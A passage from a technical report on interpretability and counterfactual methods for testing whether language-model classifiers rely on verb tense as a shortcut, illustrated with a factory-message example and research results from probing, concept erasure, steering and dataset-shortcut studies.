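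They followed this up with a controlled artificial task. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* gave no information about the label, but a probe could detect it from the trained model's activations with an accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy was also well above chance when the *c* partly or completely predicted the label. Smaller models encoded less information about the irrelevant letter and solved the task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason models retain information they don't need.

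These networks predate the transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. The problem is probably at least as serious in transformers, since pre-trained ones already contain information about tense when they start training on a new task. Failing to find tense would be more informative than finding it, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, because a model can hardly use information that its activations do not contain.

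### Verb endings in French and context in Chinese

Even when a lexical split rules out memorised verbs, a tense probe may only be detecting word endings. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found that BERT tokens that are endings, such as *-ed* and *-s*, had a consistently high influence on a tense probe in every layer. However, BERT represents more than spelling, since in its higher layers the activations for *-s* differed clearly between present-tense verbs such as "fails" and plural nouns such as "pumps".

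*Are Neural Networks Extracting Linguistic Properties or Memorizing Training Data?* (Li and Wisniewski, 2021) compared two languages that express time differently. French marks tense on the verb, while Chinese verbs never change form, so a reader has to infer the time from adverbs, aspect particles, or context. The particle *le*, for example, presents an event as complete and often suggests the past.

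The dataset contained 174,347 sentences from news commentary available in both French and Chinese. Software labeled each French sentence with its tense, and the Chinese translation received the same label. About 67% of the sentences were in the present, 27% in the past and 6% in the future. Only 16% of the Chinese sentences contained an explicit time marker.

The researchers compared three classifiers. The first used clues that linguists consider relevant to Chinese, the second was a probe on the fixed activations of a multilingual BERT, and the third was the same BERT fine-tuned to predict tense. The table gives their precision over all sentences and, in brackets, their average precision over the three tenses.

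| Classifier | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|
| List of linguistic clues | 73% (60%) | not tested |
| Probe on fixed activations | 71% (57%) | 82% (75%) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 77% (68%) | 94% (95%) |

The Chinese probe barely improved on always answering "present", which would be right about 67% of the time. It also did slightly worse than the list of clues. Li and Wisniewski conclude that BERT tends to memorise surface patterns and does not build an abstract representation of tense.

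The gap between the languages supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A Chinese sentence may not indicate when an event happens, and then no classifier could recover the label that came from the French translation. For further evidence, Li and Wisniewski sorted the test sentences by similarity to the training data. The fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 70% on the most similar Chinese sentences to 66% on the least similar. It fell almost as much for French, from 96% to 93%, so this test does little to explain the difference between the languages.

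English resembles French here, so a high score for an English tense probe could come mostly from endings. The factory could check by testing its probe on messages whose endings suggest the wrong tense, such as "Replace the damaged seal", and on messages with no tense ending, such as "The valve shut".

### Removing tense from the activations

To find out whether a model uses information, researchers can delete it from the activations and let the rest of the model run as usual. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with six grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction in the activations that the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. If *w* is a probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, each deletion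 computes

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

This removes everything along *w* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The procedure's name is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

Deleting anything from a model may harm it, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. As a second control, they gave the model the correct value of the deleted property as an extra input and retrained its last part. If its performance recovered, losing the property could explain the damage.

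Before any deletion, BERT identified 94.1% of the words in a text from its own activations for them. Deleting the information about 45 detailed part-of-speech tags reduced this to 12.3%, while random deletions reduced it to 56.5%. A probe predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample. The detailed tags include those for past-tense and present-tense verbs, so BERT lost tense along with dozens of other distinctions, and the experiment does not show how much of the damage was due to tense.

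Later work suggests that BERT does use the tags, but much less than the first experiment indicated. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 deletions to remove the same tags from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but it fell further, to 4.9%, after 765 random deletions. They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per tag, running from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that tag. After 45 of these deletions, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after 45 random ones.

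A third method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), guarantees that no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess, at least by the usual measures of error in training. Among the edits that achieve this, it makes the smallest. *LEACE* (2023) also gives a formula for cases where the property is known for each text. For a property with two values, such as past or not past, it reduces to

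*h′* = *h* − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*t* − *t̄*)

Here *t* is 1 for a past-tense text and 0 otherwise, *t̄* is its average, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average activations of the two groups.

To see what can go wrong, suppose that each of the factory's 1,000 messages has only two activations. The first is 1 if the message is in the past tense, and the second is 1 if the message is a report. The average is (1, 0.9) for past-tense messages and (0, 0.1) for the rest. The formula changes the first activation to 0.5 for every message and changes the second as follows.

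| Messages | Number | Second activation before | Second activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense reports | 450 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Past-tense instructions | 50 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Other reports | 50 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Other instructions | 450 | 0 | 0.4 |

A model that used only the first activation can no longer tell the messages apart, so the deletion reveals its reliance on tense. A model that used only the second activation, with a threshold of 0.5, still labels every message correctly. But its score for most reports has dropped from 1 to 0.6, and a tester who looked at scores instead of labels might wrongly conclude that it relied on tense. The score drops because tense and label correlate in the data, so deleting tense also removes some information about the label. Computing the averages separately for reports and instructions would avoid this, since the two tenses then differ only in the first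 activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes these two approaches and computes the averages within each class of the task.

The deletion is also incomplete. Both tenses now average 0.5, so an ordinary linear probe does not detect tense. But a rule that labels every message above 0.5 "past" would be right 900 times out of 1,000, and a non-linear probe could recover the tense of every message because each of the four groups has its own value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns of both problems, so its tests include non-linear probes.

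Many studies use a quicker version that deletes only the single direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the information. In a small transformer trained to track nested brackets, a new probe was 100% accurate after the deletion, as the original had been before it. The activations may contain the information twice, so deleting one copy leaves the other intact. The model's accuracy may then collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, and neither result shows whether it needed the information.

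Jiang then deleted directions until linear probes failed. This reduced the accuracy of two pre-trained models by 71% and 89% relative to their original accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. INLP worked better here than in the repeated BERT experiment, probably because it deleted at most 256 directions from activations with at least 768 dimensions. Tense has fewer values than a set of 45 tags, so removing it should take fewer deletions. Jiang also found that probes worked best several layers above the layer where deletion did the most damage. The factory would therefore have to try the deletion in every layer and train a new probe each time to confirm that the tense had gone.

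### Steering a model from one tense to another

Deleting tense leaves the model with activations that no real message would produce. Replacing one value with another is closer to the definition of reliance, which concerns a change of tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used this approach on OLMo2-7B, a language model that tends to choose a verb's tense to match the year it is given. The researchers replaced part of the activations for one year with the corresponding part for another and checked whether the predicted tense changed accordingly. They conclude that a small part of the activations carries the information about the year that determines the tense.

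*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) changed the tense of whole sentences in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers first collected 1,543 sentences with known tense and aspect. GPT-4o wrote some of these because rarer combinations, such as the future perfect, hardly occurred in their news texts. Linear probes identified tense almost perfectly and aspect nearly as well. The researchers then calculated a direction in the activations for each tense and each aspect.

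The directions for tense and aspect were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). Klerings and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent tense and aspect independently. But Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem. It does rule out a strong overlap, so a tester could try to change "was leaking" to "is leaking" without also changing it to "leaks".

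To steer a model, they added a multiple of the target direction to the activations each time the model generated a token:

*h′* = *h* + α*d*

The direction *d* has a length of 1, and α sets the strength. Steering required α values of 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, whose activations are larger. Klerings and colleagues counted a result as a success if the output had the target form and was neither incomplete nor highly repetitive. When the models could write any sentence, steering tense succeeded 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen, while steering aspect succeeded 66% and 51% of the time. When the models had to repeat a given sentence or put it into another form, the best rate was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect. These rates are for the best layer and strength in each case, and the researchers judged success by applying their own probes to the finished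 text.

Steering often changed more than the tense. When prompted for a random sentence, Llama generated one about the sun shining, but when steered towards the future, it generated "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." The result also depended on when steering was applied. When Llama was prompted to repeat "It is snowing", steering just before the verb produced "It was snowing", while steering every final token produced "It was a day". Adding the new tense's direction worked about as well as also subtracting the old one's. Subtracting should have helped if the directions were fully independent, so Klerings and colleagues suspect that they may not be.

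These experiments show that the directions affect which tense a model writes, but they don't test whether a classifier uses tense to choose a label. The factory could test this by adding a past-tense direction to its classifier's activations for "The pump fails" and checking whether the score for "report" rises. Steering can also change the topic of a sentence, so the score might rise because the direction carries something besides tense, such as a hint of damage. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

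### Deleting internal features by hand

All the methods so far need somebody to suspect tense in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody thought of. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few of them for any one text:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + error

The directions *vᵢ* are often called features, but this report calls them "internal features" because they are inside the model, unlike features of the text. Most of the strengths *fᵢ* are zero for a given text. To find out what an internal feature represents, a person reads the texts for which its strength is highest. If these all contained past-tense verbs, for example, the internal feature would probably represent the past tense.

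*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) uses this to remove shortcuts from a classifier. Its method, SHIFT, first estimates which internal features have the greatest effect on the classifier's accuracy. A person inspects each one and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers then set the irrelevant features to zero and, if necessary, retrain the output layer.

The researchers tested SHIFT on classifiers that sorted short biographies into professors and nurses, using the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers judged 55 of 67 influential internal features to be irrelevant for Pythia, and 43 of 46 for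 Gemma. The table shows accuracy on the test data overall and on the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: overall | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: overall | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random internal features deleted | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
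| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. For Gemma, deletion alone left accuracy on the worst group at 50%, so retraining was essential.

However, the test may have been too easy, because biographies give away gender through single words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". Deleting such words from the training texts can produce an equally accurate classifier without an autoencoder. For Pythia, deleting only internal features from right after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words, also keeps most of the improvement. The results therefore don't show that SHIFT can remove a property that depends on how words combine.

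Tense would be a harder test because the factory cannot remove the past tense from "The valve was leaking" by deleting a word, and an internal feature that responds to *-ed* would miss "broke" and "shut". The person inspecting the internal features would also need to know what the label means, since the past tense is legitimate evidence if the factory only wants a log of finished incidents.

Sparse autoencoders can still help find suspicious correlations. In preliminary work described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts. One of the internal features that counted most strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three artificial datasets, and most of those prompts were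 harmless. Deleting it made the classifier less accurate on most of the artificial datasets but had no clear effect on prompts written by people. This suggests that the correlation came from how the artificial data was produced.

### How a shortcut develops during fine-tuning

Probes can also show when a shortcut appears. To study syntactic shortcuts, such as relying on word overlap between premise and hypothesis, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on increasing numbers of MultiNLI pairs. After each round, they trained probes to predict the correct NLI label, once for MultiNLI pairs and once for pairs from HANS, the test set on which these shortcuts fail. They interpreted a higher score on MultiNLI than on HANS as a sign that the model relied on the shortcuts. The figures are for layer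 23 of 24.

| Pairs used for fine-tuning | Probe accuracy on MultiNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
| 16,000, half of them from HANS | 83% | 83% |

Neither the pre-trained model nor the model fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs showed any sign of the shortcuts. By 8,000 pairs, a gap of 15 points had appeared, mostly in the last five layers. The gap was no larger at 16,000 pairs, although Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux describe a reliance that grows with the amount of training data. They also cannot fully explain why the HANS score dropped and then recovered. Adding HANS pairs to the training data closed the gap.

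The model's own answers on HANS stayed close to chance throughout training on MultiNLI alone, even when a probe could predict the correct label 72% of the time. The activations apparently contained relevant information that the answers did not reflect. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned from labelled HANS pairs, since a second kind of probe, which needs no labels, stayed near 50%.

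The factory could run a similar test on reports in the present tense. If its classifier filed "The valve is leaking" under instructions, but a probe could identify such messages as reports from the activations, the model would have retained the information needed to classify them correctly despite relying on tense. Retraining the output layer on more present-tense reports might then be enough to correct the error.

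## Can rewriting a sentence show that a model uses its tense?

The most direct test is to change the tense of a message without changing the model. For example, a tester rewrites "The valve was leaking" as "The valve is leaking", runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs. Researchers call the new version a counterfactual edit because it shows how the message would read if one thing about it were different.

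The comparison is easiest to interpret if both versions have the same correct label. Suppose the factory counts every message about a fault as an incident report, even if the fault is still going on. A drop in the probability of "report" is then evidence that the model relies on tense. Here are four such pairs, with invented probabilities.

| Original | Probability of "report" | Edited version | Probability of "report" | Change in points |
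|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve was leaking | 95% | The valve is leaking | 62% | −33 |
| The pump was overheating | 93% | The pump is overheating | 71% | −22 |
| The hatch was stuck | 90% | The hatch is stuck | 48% | −42 |
| The alarm was not working | 88% | The alarm is not working | 81% | −7 |

The change for each pair is

Δ*p* = *p*(report, edited message) − *p*(report, original message)

and its average here is −26 points. Because each message serves as its own comparison, it doesn't matter that some messages look more like reports than others to begin with. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes (15 points) divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This gives about −3.4. With four pairs, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 4% of the time if tense had no effect.

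All four probabilities fall, but only the one for the message about the hatch drops below 50%, which changes the label. A tester who counted only changed labels would find one case in four.

### How UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts

The factory already suspects tense. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK for developers who don't know which feature to suspect.

GPT-4o, a language model, was given 5,000 MultiNLI pairs in small batches, without the labels, and asked to find recurring surface patterns unrelated to the task. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. This produced 625 candidates. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the code for each pattern with its description, and 172 patterns remained after corrections and the removal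 of duplicates.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used Fisher's exact test to find patterns associated with a label in 70% of the pairs. The test gives the probability that an association at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance. Patterns that passed had to pass again on the other 30%. They kept ten of the patterns that passed both times, based on the strength of the association, how often the pattern occurred, and how often it indicated the right label.

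UNMASK tests whether the model depends on these patterns by having GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label by working it out for the new pair without seeing the old one. If a rewrite fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01 in the paired t-test.

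The nine patterns that BERT uses and the six that RoBERTa uses met this standard in each of three training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT (points) | Pairs tested | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
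| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this row supports it only weakly. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which counts as used, but UNMASK had only 27 usable pairs for the last pattern. The paper estimates that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. About 70 pairs with the same average and spread would have been enough for significance.

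The edits also tend to remove several patterns at once. In the paper's worked example, about temples in Nepal, one rewrite removed four of the ten patterns. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the same lines of code to form balanced groups for retraining. On a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, retraining BERT's output layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as much as earlier work had achieved with groups labelled by hand. On MultiNLI, the same retraining reduced BERT's average reaction to the edits by 62%, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points and robustness did not improve, so a smaller reaction to edits does not guarantee a better classifier.

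### How good are the edits?

A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits by hand and found that 94 had kept their label (45 of 50 for MultiNLI and 49 of 50 for the online comments). The failures were mostly subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

An error rate of 10% matters when the effects are this small. If BERT correctly lowered its probability by 70 points on one edit in ten and did not react to the rest, the average fall would be 7 points, which is about the size of the weaker effects. RoBERTa's results suggest that bad edits are not the whole explanation, because it received the same edits and its average reaction to three of the patterns was below 3 points. If those edits had often changed the correct label, RoBERTa should have reacted as well.

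A pattern can also survive an edit in a form the code does not recognise. The hypothesis about Nepal originally said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form. In the accepted edit, they "cannot use the pagoda form". UNMASK's test for negation looks for "not" and "can't" as separate words, but its list does not include "cannot", so it counts the edit as free of negation.

### Why did no sentiment word pass the test?

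Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The filter again kept ten patterns for each, nearly all of them lists of words like "superb" or "terrible". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by UNMASK's standard. Removing them shifted BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 points in IMDB.

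They expected this result. They argue that a review expresses its label through sentiment words, so a test for shortcuts should return zero for those words. On this reading, a zero indicates that a cue is genuine.

A zero may not show that the model ignores the edited words. The edit has to keep a negative review negative, so if it removes "terrible", it must express the same judgement another way, perhaps with "I wanted my money back". UNMASK's published prompt, which is for NLI, rules out simply substituting a synonym, but a longer paraphrase can have the same force. A model that responds to both phrases will give the same output, even if "terrible" had a large influence on it. The test would then detect dependence on the wording beyond its meaning.

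Two of the paper's other results fit this second reading better. Erasing the sentiment patterns from BERT's activations reduced its accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%, so the model apparently needed some of that information. In the online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of a good review, so if genuine cues always had zero effect, insults should have had zero effect too.

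The zeros may also have more ordinary explanations. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so many other words still indicate the sentiment after an edit. Probabilities also change little when the model is very confident. If the difference between the two logits falls from 6 to 4, the probability drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%, which is below UNMASK's 3-point threshold. The sentiment experiment used one model and one training run, and it doesn't separate these possibilities.

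The ambiguity would affect tense whenever tense is legitimate evidence for the label. If the factory only wants finished incidents, a tester could change "The valve was leaking" to "The leak is over", which has no past-tense verb but keeps the label. A model that treats both sentences as signs of a finished incident would give the same output, and UNMASK would list tense as unused. To find out whether the model responds to the past meaning, the tester also needs to make an edit that changes the label, such as "The valve is leaking", and check whether the output changes to match.

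### Finding patterns larger than a word

UNMASK might never propose tense, because its patterns are short lines of code that search the raw text, and no single string marks the past tense.

*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) instead used a program that learned a grammar from the training sentences. The grammar is a set of rules that replace a symbol with other symbols, and eventually with words. The program started with 96 numbered symbols and no labels or grammatical terms. It adjusted the probability of each rule to make the training sentences as likely as possible, then found the most probable tree for each sentence. Each part of a tree that covers a complete phrase became a feature that a sentence either has or lacks.

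Friedman and colleagues ranked these features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature *Z* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *y*) log [ *p*(*z*, *y*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*y*)) ]

For tense in the factory's 1,000 messages, this comes to 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

For sentence pairs, one tree generates both sentences, with leaves such as "man/woman" for a word in the premise and its counterpart in the hypothesis. In SNLI, such trees revealed some of the workers' habits more precisely than counts of single words can. The next table shows BERT's accuracy on pairs with each pattern, split by whether they had the pattern's usual label.

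| Pattern | Example | Usual label | Share with that label | BERT, usual label | BERT, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb | standing/sitting | Contradiction | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subject | man/woman | Contradiction | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective | (nothing)/tall | Neutral | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Repeated verb | walking/walking | Entailment | 68.4% | 98.6% | 83.6% |

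The exceptions may simply be harder, so Friedman and colleagues also made edits. They took pairs in which the premise mentioned, say, two black dogs, and added an opposite adjective to a different noun in the hypothesis, so that the dogs were now playing with a white ball. A white ball does not contradict a black dog. BERT nevertheless predicted a contradiction in 71% of 281 cases. (Some cases included several edits, and one wrong answer was enough to count, so the rate for a single edit would be lower.)

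The trees also show how words relate to each other, which a list of attribution scores does not. In one pair that BERT misclassified, integrated gradients highlighted individual words, while the tree highlighted the phrase "through a plaza", which was in the premise but not the hypothesis. Deleting the phrase corrected BERT's answer.

A grammar learned from the factory's messages might group "was leaking" with "was overheating" and put "is leaking" elsewhere, but this isn't guaranteed. In a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, one symbol covered both "comes off" and "finds himself". Somebody would still have to look at the groups and recognise that tense distinguished them. The method is also slow on long texts, and it had to leave out about 20% of the sentence pairs in SNLI.

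### Why tense is hard to change on its own

Changing a tense usually changes what the sentence says, and sometimes its correct label.

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) changes tenses in NLI data automatically. Its program parses a sentence with a detailed grammar of English, changes the tense in the resulting representation of its meaning, and generates a new sentence. It therefore gets auxiliaries and irregular verbs right, but it could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI.

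One experiment put the premise in the future and the hypothesis in the past. All the resulting pairs were labelled neutral, on the reasoning that events at different times are less likely to affect each other. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the original pairs to 5.4% on the edited ones. It was 42.0% when the premise was in the past and the hypothesis in the future. RoBERTa seems to have used tense too little here, which is the opposite of relying on it as a shortcut.

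Some of the new labels are doubtful. As Li and colleagues point out, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". Three experts agreed with 76% of the labels for edits that were supposed to change the label, compared with 92% for edits that were supposed to preserve it. This disagreement cannot explain an accuracy of 5%, but it casts doubt on RoBERTa's score of over 99% after it was also trained on edited pairs. A model that judged the pairs as the experts did would have scored about 76%. RoBERTa had probably learned a new shortcut from the edits, labeling a pair "neutral" whenever a past tense appeared alongside a future tense, since every such pair in its new training data had that label.

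Besides clashing with words like "yesterday", a new tense can affect other verbs in the sentence. If "said" becomes "says" in "The operator said that the pump was overheating", it is unclear whether "was" should change too. Changing the tense can also change the aspect. The obvious present form of "The valve leaked" is "The valve leaks", but that describes a habit, while "The valve is leaking" describes an event in progress.

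Edits need to be checked, but software that checks for unchanged meaning does not solve the problem for tense. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, deleting the highest-scoring word changed 17.6% of DistilBERT's predictions on film reviews, but only 1.7% once the study had discarded edits that altered the meaning or read unnaturally. The study tested meaning with an NLI model, which estimates whether each version entails the other. People judged that 94.7% of the edits that passed this test had kept their label. A strict test of this kind would reject good edits of tense, because "was leaking" and "is leaking" do not entail each other. The tester needs to know instead whether the factory's label has changed.

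### How much does any rewriting change the output?

A model may react to a tense edit only because the text has changed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) switched verbs between present and past in several datasets. In a separate edit, they gave verbs the wrong number, as in "What do a barometer measure?" On film reviews, the tense edit reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to 90.1%, and the number edit reduced it to 88.2%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.6% with the tense edit and 88.7% with the number edit. These results give no sign that tense mattered more than verb number to either model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the number edit makes a sentence ungrammatical and the tense edit usually does not.

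Grammatical rewrites can affect a model too. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four language models to rate their agreement with 239 political statements from 1 to 7. They then put the statements into other grammatical constructions with the same meaning and asked again, averaging 30 answers each time. The table illustrates the constructions with sentences from the factory and gives the typical (root mean square) change in rating for two of the models.

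| Construction | Example | Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | The valve was closed by the operator | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| "It" cleft | It was the valve that the operator closed | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| "What" cleft | What the operator closed was the valve | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Support verb | The operator made an inspection | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These rewrites were meant to preserve both tense and meaning, yet the smaller model's rating often moved by about a point. A similar change after a tense edit would therefore be poor evidence that a model relies on tense.

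The models did worst when a rewrite reversed a statement's meaning, with "not" or an opposite word, and should have reversed their opinion too. The smaller Gemma model failed to reverse its opinion in up to 27% of the pairs where it had a clear opinion on both versions. Larger models made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer clear opinions, so their error rates cover a smaller share of the statements.

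Huang and colleagues then traced the effect inside the models by copying activations from a model's run on the original statement into its run on the rewrite, at the last token before the answer. Copying the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original rating most effectively. A model has probably mostly formed its answer by that point, so this result shows where the answer passes through but gives little evidence of where the model processed the passive or the cleft, as the researchers acknowledge. A tester could be more precise with tense by copying the activations at the verb itself, since "was leaking" and "is leaking" have the same number of words.

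### Rules for editing tense

Huang and colleagues told a language model to rewrite each statement by changing only the construction, keeping every name, number, modal verb and negation, and to answer "not applicable" if no such rewrite existed. They then checked the results by hand. Only 122 of the 239 statements had a version with a support verb.

Similar rules would suit the factory's test:

- Settle what counts as a report before editing anything. People who have not seen the originals should label the edited messages, and the tester should drop any pair whose label has changed.
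- Change the main verb and any other verb that has to follow it. Keep the aspect, voice, negation and modal verbs.
- Leave out messages with words like "yesterday", or remove those words from both versions.
- Mark a message as not applicable if it has no natural counterpart in the other tense. Commands fall into this group, and so do rules with "must".
- Edit some messages from past to present and others from present to past. If the model relies on tense, the probability of "report" should fall in one direction and rise in the other. If it only reacts to clumsy wording, there is no reason to expect this.
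- Pair every tense edit with a control edit of about the same size.

A change from singular to plural makes a good control. Changing "The valve was leaking" to "The valves were leaking" replaces "was", as changing it to "The valve is leaking" does, but keeps the past tense and the label. It also changes the noun, so it is a slightly larger edit than the change of tense. Suppose the plural versions of the four messages from the start of the section changed their probabilities by −3, −1, −5 and +1 points. The average change would be −2, leaving 24 of the original 26 points unexplained by a general reaction to rewriting. If the plural had lowered the probabilities by an average of 20 points, the case for reliance on tense would be much weaker.

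Even a clear result would apply only to messages that can be edited this way. Most of the factory's safety instructions can't be, because they are commands or contain "must", so we would learn a good deal about how the model treats reports but very little about how it recognises instructions.

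## Which of two cues does a model learn when the training data cannot tell them apart?

Another test needs no edited messages, so it also works for safety instructions. The tester trains a classifier on messages in which tense and content always indicate the same label, then runs it on messages in which the two cues indicate different labels.

| | Reports an incident | Gives an instruction |
|---|---|---|
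| Main verb in the past | "The valve leaked" (training, "report") | "The inspector asked everyone to keep the hatch shut" (test) |
| Main verb not in the past | "The valve is leaking" (test) | "Operators must keep the hatch shut" (training, "instruction") |

Of the factory's 1,000 messages, 450 are in each of the two training cells and 50 are in each of the two test cells. The tester keeps the 100 exceptions in the test cells out of the training data. The other 900 messages fit the rule "past tense means report" just as well as the rule "an incident means report", so the tester has to measure accuracy on the test cells, where the two rules give different answers, to find out which rule the model has learned.

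| What makes a message a "report" | Output for "The valve is leaking" | Output for "The inspector asked…" |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Instruction | Report |
| An incident | Report | Instruction |
| Either one | Report | Report |
| Both together | Instruction | Instruction |

Testing only one cell could be misleading. For example, a model for which either cue is enough would classify "The valve is leaking" correctly and seem to ignore tense.

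The design also compares only the cues that the tester thought of. If every instruction in the training data contained "must", a model could learn to label any message without "must" a report. It would then label both test messages "report", as would a model for which either tense or an incident is enough.

### Grammar against surface form

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Learning Which Features Matter* to test whether RoBERTa tends to learn grammatical features or surface features. Their dataset, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, giving 20 tasks. The grammatical features are whether the main verb ends in *-ing*, whether the sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb, whether it contains an adjective, and whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue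 is likely to sleep". The surface features are whether the sentence contains "the", begins with "the", has "the" before "a", is in title case, or exceeds a certain length.

In one task, the training sentences whose main verb ends in *-ing* are exactly the ones that contain "the". The other sentences have an *-ing* verb in a subordinate clause, as in "Cats who are eating mice purr", so a model cannot succeed by looking for *-ing* anywhere in the sentence.

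The *-ing* form marks aspect, so the tasks that use the irregular past are the closer match for tense. They contrast verbs like "slept" with plural present forms like "meow". Neither has a regular ending or an auxiliary that would reveal the tense, and the tasks use a lexical split, so memorising verbs would not help.

The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature on its own, and set aside results where it could not. They then scored the models by the correlation between their answers and the grammatical feature on the test sentences. If half of the test sentences have the feature and errors are equally common in both halves, the score is

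score = 2*p* − 1

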